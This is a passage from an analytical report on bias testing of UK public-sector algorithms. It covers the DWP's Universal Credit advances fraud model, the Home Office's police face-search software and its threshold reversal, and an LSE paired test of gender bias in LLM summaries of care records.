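The main test results are in the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment that covers April 2024 to March 2025. The department compares groups by relative likelihood, which is the share of one group that experiences an outcome divided by the comparator group's share. If the model referred 3% of one group's requests and 2% of the comparator's, the relative likelihood of referral would be 1.5. The comparator is always the largest group, because its figures are the least affected by chance.

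The department also calculates the relative likelihood of a correct referral, which compares the model's precision between groups. It looks only at the requests that the model referred, and counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refused to pay.

Each ratio has a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If the range excludes 1, the department calls the gap statistically significant. With hundreds of thousands of requests, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the department also asks whether the gap is large enough to matter. It calls a gap "notable" if the ratio falls outside 0.80 to 1.25. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.80, so swapping the two groups does not change whether a gap counts as notable.

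This band is a version of the four-fifths rule, which American regulators adopted in 1978 to judge hiring tests. Because referral is a burden rather than a benefit like being hired, the rule can give opposite answers depending on whether it compares the shares of people referred or the shares not referred. If a model refers 2% of one group and 5% of another, people in the second group are 2.5 times as likely to face a check, which fails the rule. But the shares not referred are 98% and 95%, a ratio of 0.97, which passes. The DWP applied the rule to referrals, which is stricter.

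### The results for 2024–25

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
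| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every gap in the table is statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

The department did not publish the percentages behind these ratios, but the ratios still set a minimum for the measure Amsterdam chose, the share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. If a group's referrals are correct less often than the comparator's, the group's relative likelihood of being wrongly referred must be higher than its relative likelihood of being referred. For people aged 55 to 65, the relative likelihood of being wrongly referred is therefore above 2.80, and would be about 4.0 if half the comparator's referrals were correct. For non-UK nationals, it is about 2.3 on any plausible assumption. Amsterdam stopped its pilot over gaps of around 22%.

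The choice of comparison group affects which gaps look serious. The figure of 0.86 for people aged 45 to 54 counts as "not notable" because the department compared them with people aged 35 to 44. Compared with people aged 25 to 34, the figure would be 0.70 (0.86 ÷ 1.22), well outside the band.

The department urges caution about the oldest group, which made up only 0.1% of the data. People of that age can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from an older benefit, so their claims are unusual. The department withheld the model's scale of use from the public register, but its own ratios set an upper limit. The model cannot have referred more than 100% of any group, so the figure of 49.24 means it referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 (100 ÷ 49.24), at most 5.7% from people aged 55 to 65, and less than 6% of all requests.

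### When both ratios point the same way

The DWP treats a result as good when the two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. It reasons that if the model refers a group more often, and those referrals are also more often correct, the higher referral rate reflects actual fraud. The results for claimants under 35 meet this standard, but those for older claimants and non-UK nationals do not. The department concedes that for the older age groups the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

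Couples and people reporting an illness also pass, because both of their ratios are below 1, but this is weak reassurance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model refers 1,000 of 50,000 requests from single claimants and 200 of those referrals are correct. At the published ratios, it would refer 830 of 50,000 requests from couples, and about 40 of those referrals would be correct. Caseworkers would needlessly check 790 couples' requests and 800 single people's, but find a fifth as much fraud among the couples. For people reporting an illness, the model would make 370 referrals, of which about 41 would be correct. They would face far fewer needless checks, although a referral would still be a poorer guide to fraud than for other people. The department's own tables show that couples and people reporting an illness have lower referral rates and lower rates of correct referrals, but its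 summary describes both rates as higher.

The criterion is flawed because it treats the share of correct referrals as if it were the amount of fraud in the whole group. If a model worked equally well for two groups but one had more fraud, it would refer more requests from that group, and its referrals could be correct about equally often in both. The figures for non-UK nationals (2.27 and 0.97) fit that pattern much better than the figures for couples do, yet the department's criterion flags non-UK nationals but not couples. The department treats an inconsistency as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of discrimination.

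### What the outcome test can detect

A better-known way to use the share of correct referrals is the outcome test, usually credited to the economist Gary Becker. It compares the results of decisions across groups to check whether the decision-maker applied the same standard to everyone. If police search the cars of two groups and find contraband less often in one, they are probably searching that group on weaker evidence. By this measure, the DWP's model refers people over 45, couples and people reporting an illness on weaker evidence than others, but the test shows no such problem for non-UK nationals.

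The outcome test has a known weakness. It averages over all the selected cases, including the obvious ones, but only the borderline cases show what standard the model applied. Suppose a model refers every request with at least a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Of 100 referrals from one group, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 30% chance, so about 60 are correct. Of 100 from another group, 10 have a 90% chance and 90 have a 30% chance, so about 36 are correct. The ratio of the second group's success rate to the first's is 0.60, although the model applied the same standard to both.

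Two groups can also have the same share of correct referrals even if the model holds them to different standards. Suppose it referred 80 requests from a third group, 50 with a 90% chance of fraud and 30 with a 10% chance. About 48 referrals, or 60%, would be correct, the same share as in the first group. But 30 people in the third group would have faced a check on evidence too weak to trigger one for anybody in the first. The 0.97 for non-UK nationals could conceal a similar difference in standards.

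The DWP's model presumably applies a single threshold to everyone's score, so groups would face different standards only if the same score implied a different risk of fraud for each. The department could check this by comparing how often referrals that scored just above the threshold were correct in each group. A much lower rate for people aged 55 to 65 would mean the model was overestimating their risk. If the rates were equal, the explanation would be that older claimants' referrals included fewer obvious frauds. The department holds the scores and the decisions, but the published assessment includes no such comparison.

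### A refusal as the right answer

All of these calculations depend on caseworkers' decisions. A refused advance counts as a correctly identified fraud, whether or not anyone later proved it. Suppose 20 in 100 referrals of UK nationals are fraudulent, but only 12 in 100 referrals of non-UK nationals are. If caseworkers, perhaps unsure about foreign documents, wrongly refuse another 7 of the non-UK nationals, the department will count 19 correct referrals and report a ratio of 0.95. The model's error and the caseworkers' error would cancel out in the statistics, even though non-UK nationals were subject to both. Staff reluctant to find fault with some groups, as in Amsterdam, would distort the figures the other way. The model may also have learned the same biases from earlier decisions.

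The DWP has taken a sensible precaution against automation bias. It does not show caseworkers a risk score or tell them that the model generated a referral. It also mixes in some requests that the model rated as low risk, so a referral alone is weaker evidence that something is wrong. This makes it harder for staff simply to copy the model, but they can still see who the claimant is because they review all the relevant information.

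The department could also give the same requests to two caseworkers and measure how often they disagree. It could then count how many refused claimants later received an advance on a new request.

### The random sample

The low-risk requests in the mix also serve as a control sample, which lets the Department for Work and Pensions count the frauds that the model misses. The department combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests, and compares the share of fraud that caseworkers find in the combined sample with the share they find among the model's referrals. The share among the referrals is 2.9 times as high, which is why the department says the model is around three times as effective as random selection.

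The department says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", but it is unclear what this means. If half the sample were high-risk, that half alone would give the sample at least half the model's success rate, and the ratio of the model's rate to the sample's could not exceed 2. The department must therefore have weighted the results, or drawn the same fraction of all high-risk requests as of all low-risk ones.

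If the sample does mirror all requests, the model's recall, the share of fraudulent requests it catches, equals the share of all requests it refers multiplied by 2.9. It refers less than 6% of requests, so although it is about three times better than chance, it catches at most about 17% of the fraudulent ones.

Most referrals are probably wrong. The department estimates that fraud and error accounted for between zero and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances in 2024–25, or at most 7.5%. If the same percentage applied to the number of requests, at most about 22% of referrals would be correct. This is a rough guide, because the estimate measures money rather than requests and leaves out fraud that the department stopped. But for half the referrals to be correct, about 17% of all requests would have to be fraudulent.

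The control sample could also show how common fraud is in each group and whether the model misses more of it in some groups than in others. Either figure would be a better basis for judging a gap in referrals between groups than the share of referrals that are correct. The department has published neither, perhaps because the sample is too small to divide by group. Schofield told MPs that the department has no formal random programme to measure the exact share of advance requests that are fraudulent.

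### What the department could not test

Claimants can choose whether to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and religion. The DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the group being studied gave an answer other than "prefer not to say". The response rate among claimants whom the model had rated as high risk was below that level. The department therefore measured only one protected characteristic, age, which it knew for everyone from their dates of birth. It also could not examine combinations of protected characteristics.

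The department had nationality data, but says that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010. That is hard to reconcile with section 9 of the Act, which defines race to include nationality. In an internal analysis from February 2024, the department had reported significant disparities "for all the protected characteristics analysed", including nationality, disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In the 2025 assessment, however, it warned readers not to treat a reported illness as a measure of disability, or a joint claim as a measure of marriage.

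A minimum response rate is reasonable because missing answers make the results uncertain. If 60% of people answer and half of those are women, the share of women overall could be anything from 30% to 70%. But incomplete data can still reveal a large gap. Suppose half of the 60% who answered belonged to an ethnic group known to make up 15% of all claimants. Even if nobody who skipped the question belonged to it, the group would account for 30% of referrals, twice its share of claimants. Where the department now publishes nothing, it could publish these minimum and maximum figures with a warning.

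Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told MPs the DWP may have created "algorithmic systems that are untestable for discrimination" while using that limitation to excuse itself from its legal duty. "Untestable" is too strong, because the department could collect better data, for example by asking a random sample of referred claimants again. But Amnesty has identified a bad incentive, because an operator that does not collect data on ethnicity will never find a disparity by ethnicity and can then report that it has no evidence of one.

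In its February 2024 analysis, the department said it had no immediate concerns about race, sex or the other characteristics it had not analysed, because its safeguards applied to everyone. A safeguard can apply to everyone and still work less well for some people, and the department had none of the measurements needed to tell whether its safeguards did.

### The department's defence and the money saved

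The DWP's main safeguard is the caseworker's review, which it says has little effect on legitimate claimants. When the model referred a request and a caseworker then approved it, half of the claimants waited a day or less for their money. Most people whose requests were not stopped by any fraud control were paid on the day they asked. Other fraud checks cause the same median delay. For most people, this delay is a much smaller harm than the home visits and debts at stake in Amsterdam and the Dutch childcare scandal.

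A median does not show the longest waits, though, and the department gives no separate figures for older claimants or non-UK nationals. The calculation also leaves out anyone whom a caseworker wrongly refused. A wrongful refusal is the most serious error in the process for someone who has asked for an advance because they cannot pay a bill.

The savings are also small. Schofield put the direct saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers rejected after a referral. That is about 2,300 rejections and at most £1.7 million a year, for a benefit that pays out £0.8 billion in advances. If no more than 22% of referrals are correct, caseworkers also checked and then approved at least 8,000 referred requests a year. Trendall reports that when the journalists asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model, the department did not say.

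The department also credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, but its estimates do not isolate the model's effect. It put losses at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and at zero to £60 million in 2024–25. The National Audit Office says the model was introduced in the year after the first estimate. The two ranges overlap, and the department introduced other controls over the same years. At the Public Accounts Committee hearing *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Schofield mentioned identity checks first and told MPs the department had applied machine learning in "quite a limited way". The model may deter some fraudsters without flagging them, but nobody has measured that.

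Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the small saving raises questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The figures support her concern, because the department could more easily defend large gaps between groups if the model prevented a large share of the fraud, or if the department had shown that a model with smaller gaps would catch much less.

### From redacted analysis to published figures

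Outsiders pressed for these results for years. The Public Law Project gave MPs evidence that an early version of the model had disadvantaged older people, disabled people and some nationalities. The department admitted that this pilot "did not work very well at first", and promised to publish analysis of bias in its 2023–24 annual accounts.

The February 2024 analysis became public only after the Public Law Project requested it under freedom of information law. The DWP had blacked out which age groups the model referred more often and how nationalities differed, saying that fraudsters could exploit the details. Readers could see that disparities existed, but not how large they were or whom they affected. MPs then asked the department to share its latest results, "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. The department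 published the full ratios on 17 July 2025.

A department that reveals which details of a claim raise its score does risk helping fraudsters. But a ratio for people aged 55 to 65 reveals very little about those details, and the department's earlier redactions are harder to defend because it published such ratios in 2025. It has continued to withhold much else, including how much data is behind the model and how it processes that data. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch says the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The group wants the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias.

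### The promised retest

In July 2025 the DWP promised to retrain the model and then repeat the analysis to see whether the gaps for age and nationality had shrunk. Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the Public Accounts Committee on 10 July about an effectiveness assessment, and Parliament published the letter on 3 September. But by early December 2026 the department did not appear to have published new fairness ratios, so there was no public evidence that retraining had narrowed the gaps.

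Meanwhile, another watchdog, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), had closed its inquiry into possible discrimination by nationality. The IMA protects the rights of European citizens who stayed in the UK after Brexit. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), published in August, it decided to take no further action. After seeing information from the department, some of it classified, the IMA was satisfied that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model.

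That finding does not explain the ratio of 2.27. Amsterdam's model did not use nationality either, and it still wrongly flagged more migrants. The IMA also concluded that the European citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. This could be true, since they are only some of the non-UK nationals in the country, but the public figures don't show them separately.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. She said the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally correct, since the advances model sends requests to a caseworker for review. But the department had published referral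 ratios for that model a year earlier.

The DWP is now testing another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The National Audit Office reports that the department's existing reviews found errors in 20% of the claims examined in 2024–25, compared with errors in 24% of a random sample used for the official fraud statistics, although targeted reviews should find errors more often than random ones. The DWP says the two figures are hard to compare because the random sample counts any incorrect payment of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger errors. The department won't know whether the new model is better than picking claims at random unless staff judge a random set of claims by the same standard as those the model selects.

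## Police face search in the UK

The bias tests in Amsterdam and at the DWP depended on staff judgements about which cases were suspect. Tests of face search can be more reliable, because testers can know for certain who is in each photograph. In winter 2023 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test the software police use to search photographs of people they have detained. NPL found the software returned wrong matches far more often for some groups than for others. Police chiefs adopted a setting that greatly reduced the difference, but abandoned it the following month because forces were getting fewer leads.

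### How a search works

UK police forces share records through the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test, the database includes about 19 million custody photographs, and forces search them around 25,000 times a month. They are usually trying to identify someone in a picture, such as a still from a shop camera or a video doorbell.

A trained user submits this picture, called the probe image. Software made by Cognitec scores the stored photographs for similarity to the probe and returns the closest as candidates. Two settings, the maximum number of candidates and the threshold, control the list. The user then decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe. If the user finds a match, an investigating officer checks it again and is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

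A wrong match can harm someone whose old custody photograph looks similar to the probe image, because they may become a suspect in a crime they know nothing about. It does no direct harm to the person in the probe image, who may well be the offender.

No single public body fully fits the description of an operator. The Home Office bought the software and provides the database jointly with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. The NPCC ordered the threshold change, and the individual forces run the searches and deal with the results.

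### Searching for people who are not there

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the Police Cadets, a youth organisation. Of these, 168 described themselves as white, 111 as Black, 98 as Asian and 24 as having mixed or other backgrounds. All of them posed for custody-style photographs, and almost all also took selfies and were photographed with a smartphone and an ordinary camera, indoors and outdoors.

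NPL added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police. It balanced the police images so that about 30,000 came from each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders. The testers then searched this combined set, called the gallery, 3,513 times with the volunteers' other photographs and counted how often the software returned the right person.

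They also ran 3,914 searches after removing the volunteer's own photograph from the gallery, so any candidate returned was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned someone above the threshold.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold returns a candidate even when the right person isn't in the gallery, so NPL repeated the analysis at five thresholds.

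| Threshold | True match returned | False positive rate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

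The overall figures for Black people hide a large difference between women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a wrong candidate about 10% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a Black man. Among Asian subjects, the rate was 3.0% for women and 5.3% for men, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate also varied with age, and was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

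A high threshold creates a different inequality, in how often the software finds the true match. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found the true match for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. Among Black men it was 83%. This threshold best protects innocent people in the database, but it makes the tool less useful for identifying people from some groups, including victims and missing people. A threshold of 0.85 looks like the best compromise on these photographs. The software found the true match for about 97% of both white and Black subjects, and NPL judged the gaps in false positives too small to be statistically significant.

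### The setting police used

The Home Office said that "at the operational setting used by police" the software returned the true match in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery, but it did not say what that setting was. Both the Home Office and the NPCC refused to disclose it when journalists asked, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian.

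In NPL's tests, the software found the true match 97.4% of the time at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so a figure "over 99%" implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office also accepted that, at the operational setting, the software was more likely to return wrong candidates from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". NPL found no significant gap between groups at 0.85, so this also suggests a threshold below 0.85.

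The best-known false positive rates, 0.04% for white, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black subjects, were measured at the 0.80 threshold. If police used that threshold, these rates accompany the 99% figure. If they used a lower one, the rates on the same photographs would have been higher for every group. The Home Office's summary gave the 99% figure but none of the false positive rates, which were in the full report.

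Neither figure applies directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a shop camera may capture a blurred face from above. The software probably misses more people in such pictures. The police database is also more than 100 times as large as NPL's gallery, so many more strangers in it could resemble the probe. That should raise the false positive rate, although poor pictures may lower the scores of both right and wrong candidates. NPL notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

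### How big the gap is

Wilding and Boffey write that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women at certain settings. This is right at a setting of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. Black women's rate was 12 times as high at 0.75 and less than five times as high at 0.70. But the gap between the two rates grew from about 10 percentage points at 0.80 to 35 at 0.75 and 57 at 0.70, so Black women fared by far the worst at 0.70, even though the ratio was smallest there.

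The very large ratios are also unstable because their denominators are close to zero. The 0.04% rate for white subjects probably comes from a single wrong match, since its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved it) is as large as the rate. One more wrong match would have halved the ratio, and one fewer would have made it infinite. The rate for Black women is more reliable but still imprecise, because it is based on 60 women and several photographs of the same woman are not independent tests. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the rate for white subjects, so there is little doubt that the gap is real.

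NPL also estimated whose faces would wrongly appear if the mix of people in the probe images matched the mix of people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of the top wrong candidates, Asian men 27%, Black men 16% and Black women 9%. NPL concludes that the mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the bias in the software. This is true of the totals but understates the bias, because white men are 69% of the people arrested in the figures NPL used, Asian men 7% and Black women 1%. Black women's share of the wrong candidates would therefore be about nine times their share of the searches, and white men's share would be less than half of theirs. The real proportions will differ because the police database, unlike NPL's gallery, does not contain equal numbers from each group.

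### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office already had signs of the problem from its own tests. After Cognitec's current algorithm went into service in 2021, the department found that it produced seven times as many correct matches as the old one, but also more wrong matches for women than for men and differences between racial groups. Wilding and Boffey report that in September 2024 police chiefs learned from NPL's review that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under.

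The NPCC responded by ordering a higher threshold. According to its documents, the change significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them results "of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed its decision in October.

The police had a serious argument that a search that returns nothing may leave a rapist unidentified, while a trained user can dismiss an obviously wrong face in moments. An investigator with no other leads might reasonably prefer ten wrong candidates and one right one to an empty list. The Home Office also says that no decision is based on the software alone, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

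Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, replied that the reversal raises the question of whether it is useful only if its users accept bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Police gain the extra leads, while innocent people in the database, disproportionately from some ethnic groups, bear the risk of being wrongly matched. The lack of reported wrongful arrests does not show that nobody has been harmed, because nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

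### What the lost matches were

The fall from 56% to 14% would mean the tool had lost three-quarters of its value only if right and wrong matches disappeared in equal proportion. A higher threshold is meant to remove mainly wrong matches.

Of every 1,000 searches, 560 return someone at the old threshold and 140 at the new one. Suppose first that police photographs are as good as NPL's and that the new threshold is 0.90, which finds 91.9% of the people who are in the database and returns no false positives. All 140 results are then correct, so about 152 of the 1,000 people were in the database. The old threshold found at most those 152, so police lost at most 12 true leads through the change, and about 408 searches that had returned only wrong faces now return no one.

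Now suppose the photographs are poor and half of the 1,000 people are in the database. Searches at the old threshold find 450 of them, and another 110 searches return only wrong faces. Searches at the new threshold find only 140, because blurred images score badly even against the right person, so police lose 310 true leads. Both cases produce the same fall as the NPCC recorded.

The truth could lie between these cases or outside them. In the good-photograph case, nearly half of the searches for people not in the database would have to return a wrong face at the old threshold. NPL found a lower rate even at 0.70, though the much larger database might explain the difference. Figures from Scotland also suggest that a possible match is often not a real one. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that Police Scotland had 81 positive matches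 in 4,006 searches, or 2%. This rate may not apply elsewhere, because some of the searches used a separate database of child abuse images and Police Scotland may use the tool for different kinds of cases.

Police could have answered the question directly by running a few thousand recent probe images at both thresholds and counting how many of the candidates lost at the higher one had turned out, on other evidence, to be the right person. They could also have tried a threshold in between. Nothing published shows that the NPCC did either before it reversed the change. It had good evidence that the higher threshold reduced bias, but knew much less about how many correct matches were lost.

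### A year before publication

The Home Office published NPL's report on 4 December 2025, about 14 months after the reversal, on the day it began a public consultation on police use of face recognition. The department said police had reissued their training and guidance and that it had bought replacement software. It did not mention that police had raised the threshold and lowered it again, which Wilding and Boffey revealed a week later from NPCC documents.

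The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had not known about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She called this "disappointing". Because the ICO did not know about the police's decision, it could not ask for the comparison of thresholds that they had apparently not made. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, also asked for such research to reach regulators promptly.

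### Whether officers caught the wrong matches

The case for the lower threshold depends on human review. If trained users and investigators reject nearly all the wrong candidates, a high false positive rate mainly wastes their time. NPL said it did not test whether they do, because its study covered only the results the software returned.

Checking the software's candidates against the probe is harder than comparing two random strangers, whom an officer can usually tell apart at once. The software has searched millions of faces and picked out the ones most like the probe, so even the wrong candidates may look to an officer like the person in it. A blurred probe makes the task harder still because it shows fewer details that could rule anyone out.

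In December 2025 the Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the tool. The inspectorate had earlier urged forces to "fully exploit" it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Its report came out in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored images.) Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found users submitting blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and forces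 keeping custody images they should have deleted.

The Home Office had cited these safeguards a year earlier, when it said investigators must "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry". The inspectors found that some did not. Their findings don't show how often this happened, or what share of wrong matches the trained users rejected before an investigator saw them. Police could measure that share by giving users candidate lists known to contain no true match and counting how many wrong faces they accept, much as the EDPS advises for automated decisions. They could also compare the results by ethnicity and sex, because users might reject wrong candidates less reliably for some groups, which would add to the software's bias.

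According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That would leave police with about 590 lists of possible matches to check each day. The 74% share would also be higher than the 56% recorded before police raised the threshold in 2024. If both figures count the same thing, the share rose because something changed, perhaps the threshold, the quality of the images or the kinds of case.

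CaraComp also reports that police did not always record their searches, and Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch made the same complaint. This weakens the earlier reassurance about wrongful arrests, because someone officers question over a wrong match may be unable to find out why, and a force cannot count mistakes from searches it did not record. The ICO's audits found in 2026 that forces complied less well with data protection law when searching stored images than when using live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

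Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on face recognition, said police remained committed to using the tool ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". The inspectorate did not call for forces to stop using the tool. Kathryn Stone, the inspector responsible, asked for stronger national standards and clearer law, and said forces must be able to show that decisions remain subject to human judgement.

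### The replacement algorithm

As a longer-term solution, the Home Office chose a different algorithm, from the company Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. NPL tested that algorithm too, using a similar method and the same volunteers' photographs. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the Idemia algorithm can search accurately "using settings at which there is no significant demographic variation in performance".

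This is good news, but less reassuring than it seems. NPL also found no significant gap in false positives with Cognitec's software at a setting of 0.85, but police appear to have used a lower one. The new algorithm's value will depend on how many true matches it still finds at its fair settings when the photographs are poor, and on whether police keep to those settings. The summary says that policing can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", which leaves room for another reversal if forces again complain of too few leads.

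Whether a test finds "no significant variation" also depends on its size. Suppose one Black woman in 50 had a face that the new algorithm regularly confused with other people's. A sample of 60 Black women would include no such women about 30% of the time, and the test would then miss the problem. Testing many more volunteers would give a more reliable result, as would the monitoring that the Home Office promises once the service is running.

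Some of the best systems elsewhere still have much higher error rates for some groups than for others. CaraComp cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, which found that the top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These are two extreme groups, and the ratio does not show how common the errors are. If the lower rate were one in a million comparisons, the higher would be about one in 2,800. That might be tolerable at a passport gate, which compares a traveller with one photograph, but a search that compared an older West African woman with 3,000 women like her would produce a wrong match more often than not.

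The age pattern is also the opposite of the one NPL found, since Cognitec's software made the fewest false matches among people over 41. Different algorithms can evidently fail on different groups, so a police force can't assume that another product's test results, good or bad, apply to its own. For example, NPL's 2023 test of the NEC algorithm used by the Metropolitan and South Wales forces found no demographic variation in searches of stored images, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*. But that result is hard to compare with Cognitec's without knowing the threshold used, because Cognitec's software also identified nearly everyone in every group when NPL applied no threshold.

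### Live cameras and the planned law

Some forces also use live face recognition, in which cameras scan people in the street and compare them with a watchlist. Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. A wrong match affects the person immediately. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner in London, says cameras misidentified him and officers detained him for 30 minutes, until he proved who he was.

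Essex Police responded to possible bias differently from the NPCC. It paused its live cameras after identifying potential risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Pausing one force's live cameras is less disruptive than losing a national database search, and the force can still search its stored images in the meantime. But the pause shows that an operator can stop and investigate before anyone has proved harm, as Amsterdam did.

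Neither decision followed from a specific legal duty. The inspectors found no comprehensive statute governing police use of face recognition. They said this made it harder for forces to know what the law allows and which safeguards the public needs. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of this and future technologies.

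A legal duty to test for bias alone would not have stopped police chiefs from lowering the threshold in 2024. The Home Office had already commissioned an independent test that found the bias, and police chiefs had the result when they made the decision. The watchdog could have changed the decision only if police had been required to send it the findings and to justify the lower threshold with evidence of how many true matches they had missed at the higher one.

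## AI summaries of care records

A paired test can reveal bias in AI summaries of care records without a correct summary to compare them with. The tester changes one detail of a record, such as the person's gender, and compares the summaries produced from the two versions. If the detail has no bearing on the person's care, changing it should make no consistent difference to the summary.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), applied this test to the records of 617 older people from a London council. Google's Gemma model mentioned health problems less often when the same record described a woman rather than a man, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. The result matters because councils allocate care according to need, and a manager or social worker new to a case may form a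 first impression from the summary.

### Making the second record

Rickman took the passage in which a social worker describes the person's needs from records on 3,046 people, written between 2010 and 2020. Of these passages, 2,030 had at least 200 words. Rickman removed near-duplicates and passages over 500 words, which were too long for the computer's memory. He also removed passages that would not make sense or would describe a different situation if the gender were changed, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy.

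Llama 3 then copied out each passage, correcting only spelling and punctuation, and produced a second copy with the gender changed. An 87-year-old Mrs Smith became an 87-year-old Mr Smith with the same flat and difficulty walking. Without the corrected copy of the original, only the swapped version would have had clean spelling, and the models might have responded to that difference. Rickman discarded any pair whose versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". Of the 617 remaining pairs, 361 were originally about women and 256 about men.

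Gemma, Llama 3 and two older models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. That produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The university's press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), wrongly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.)

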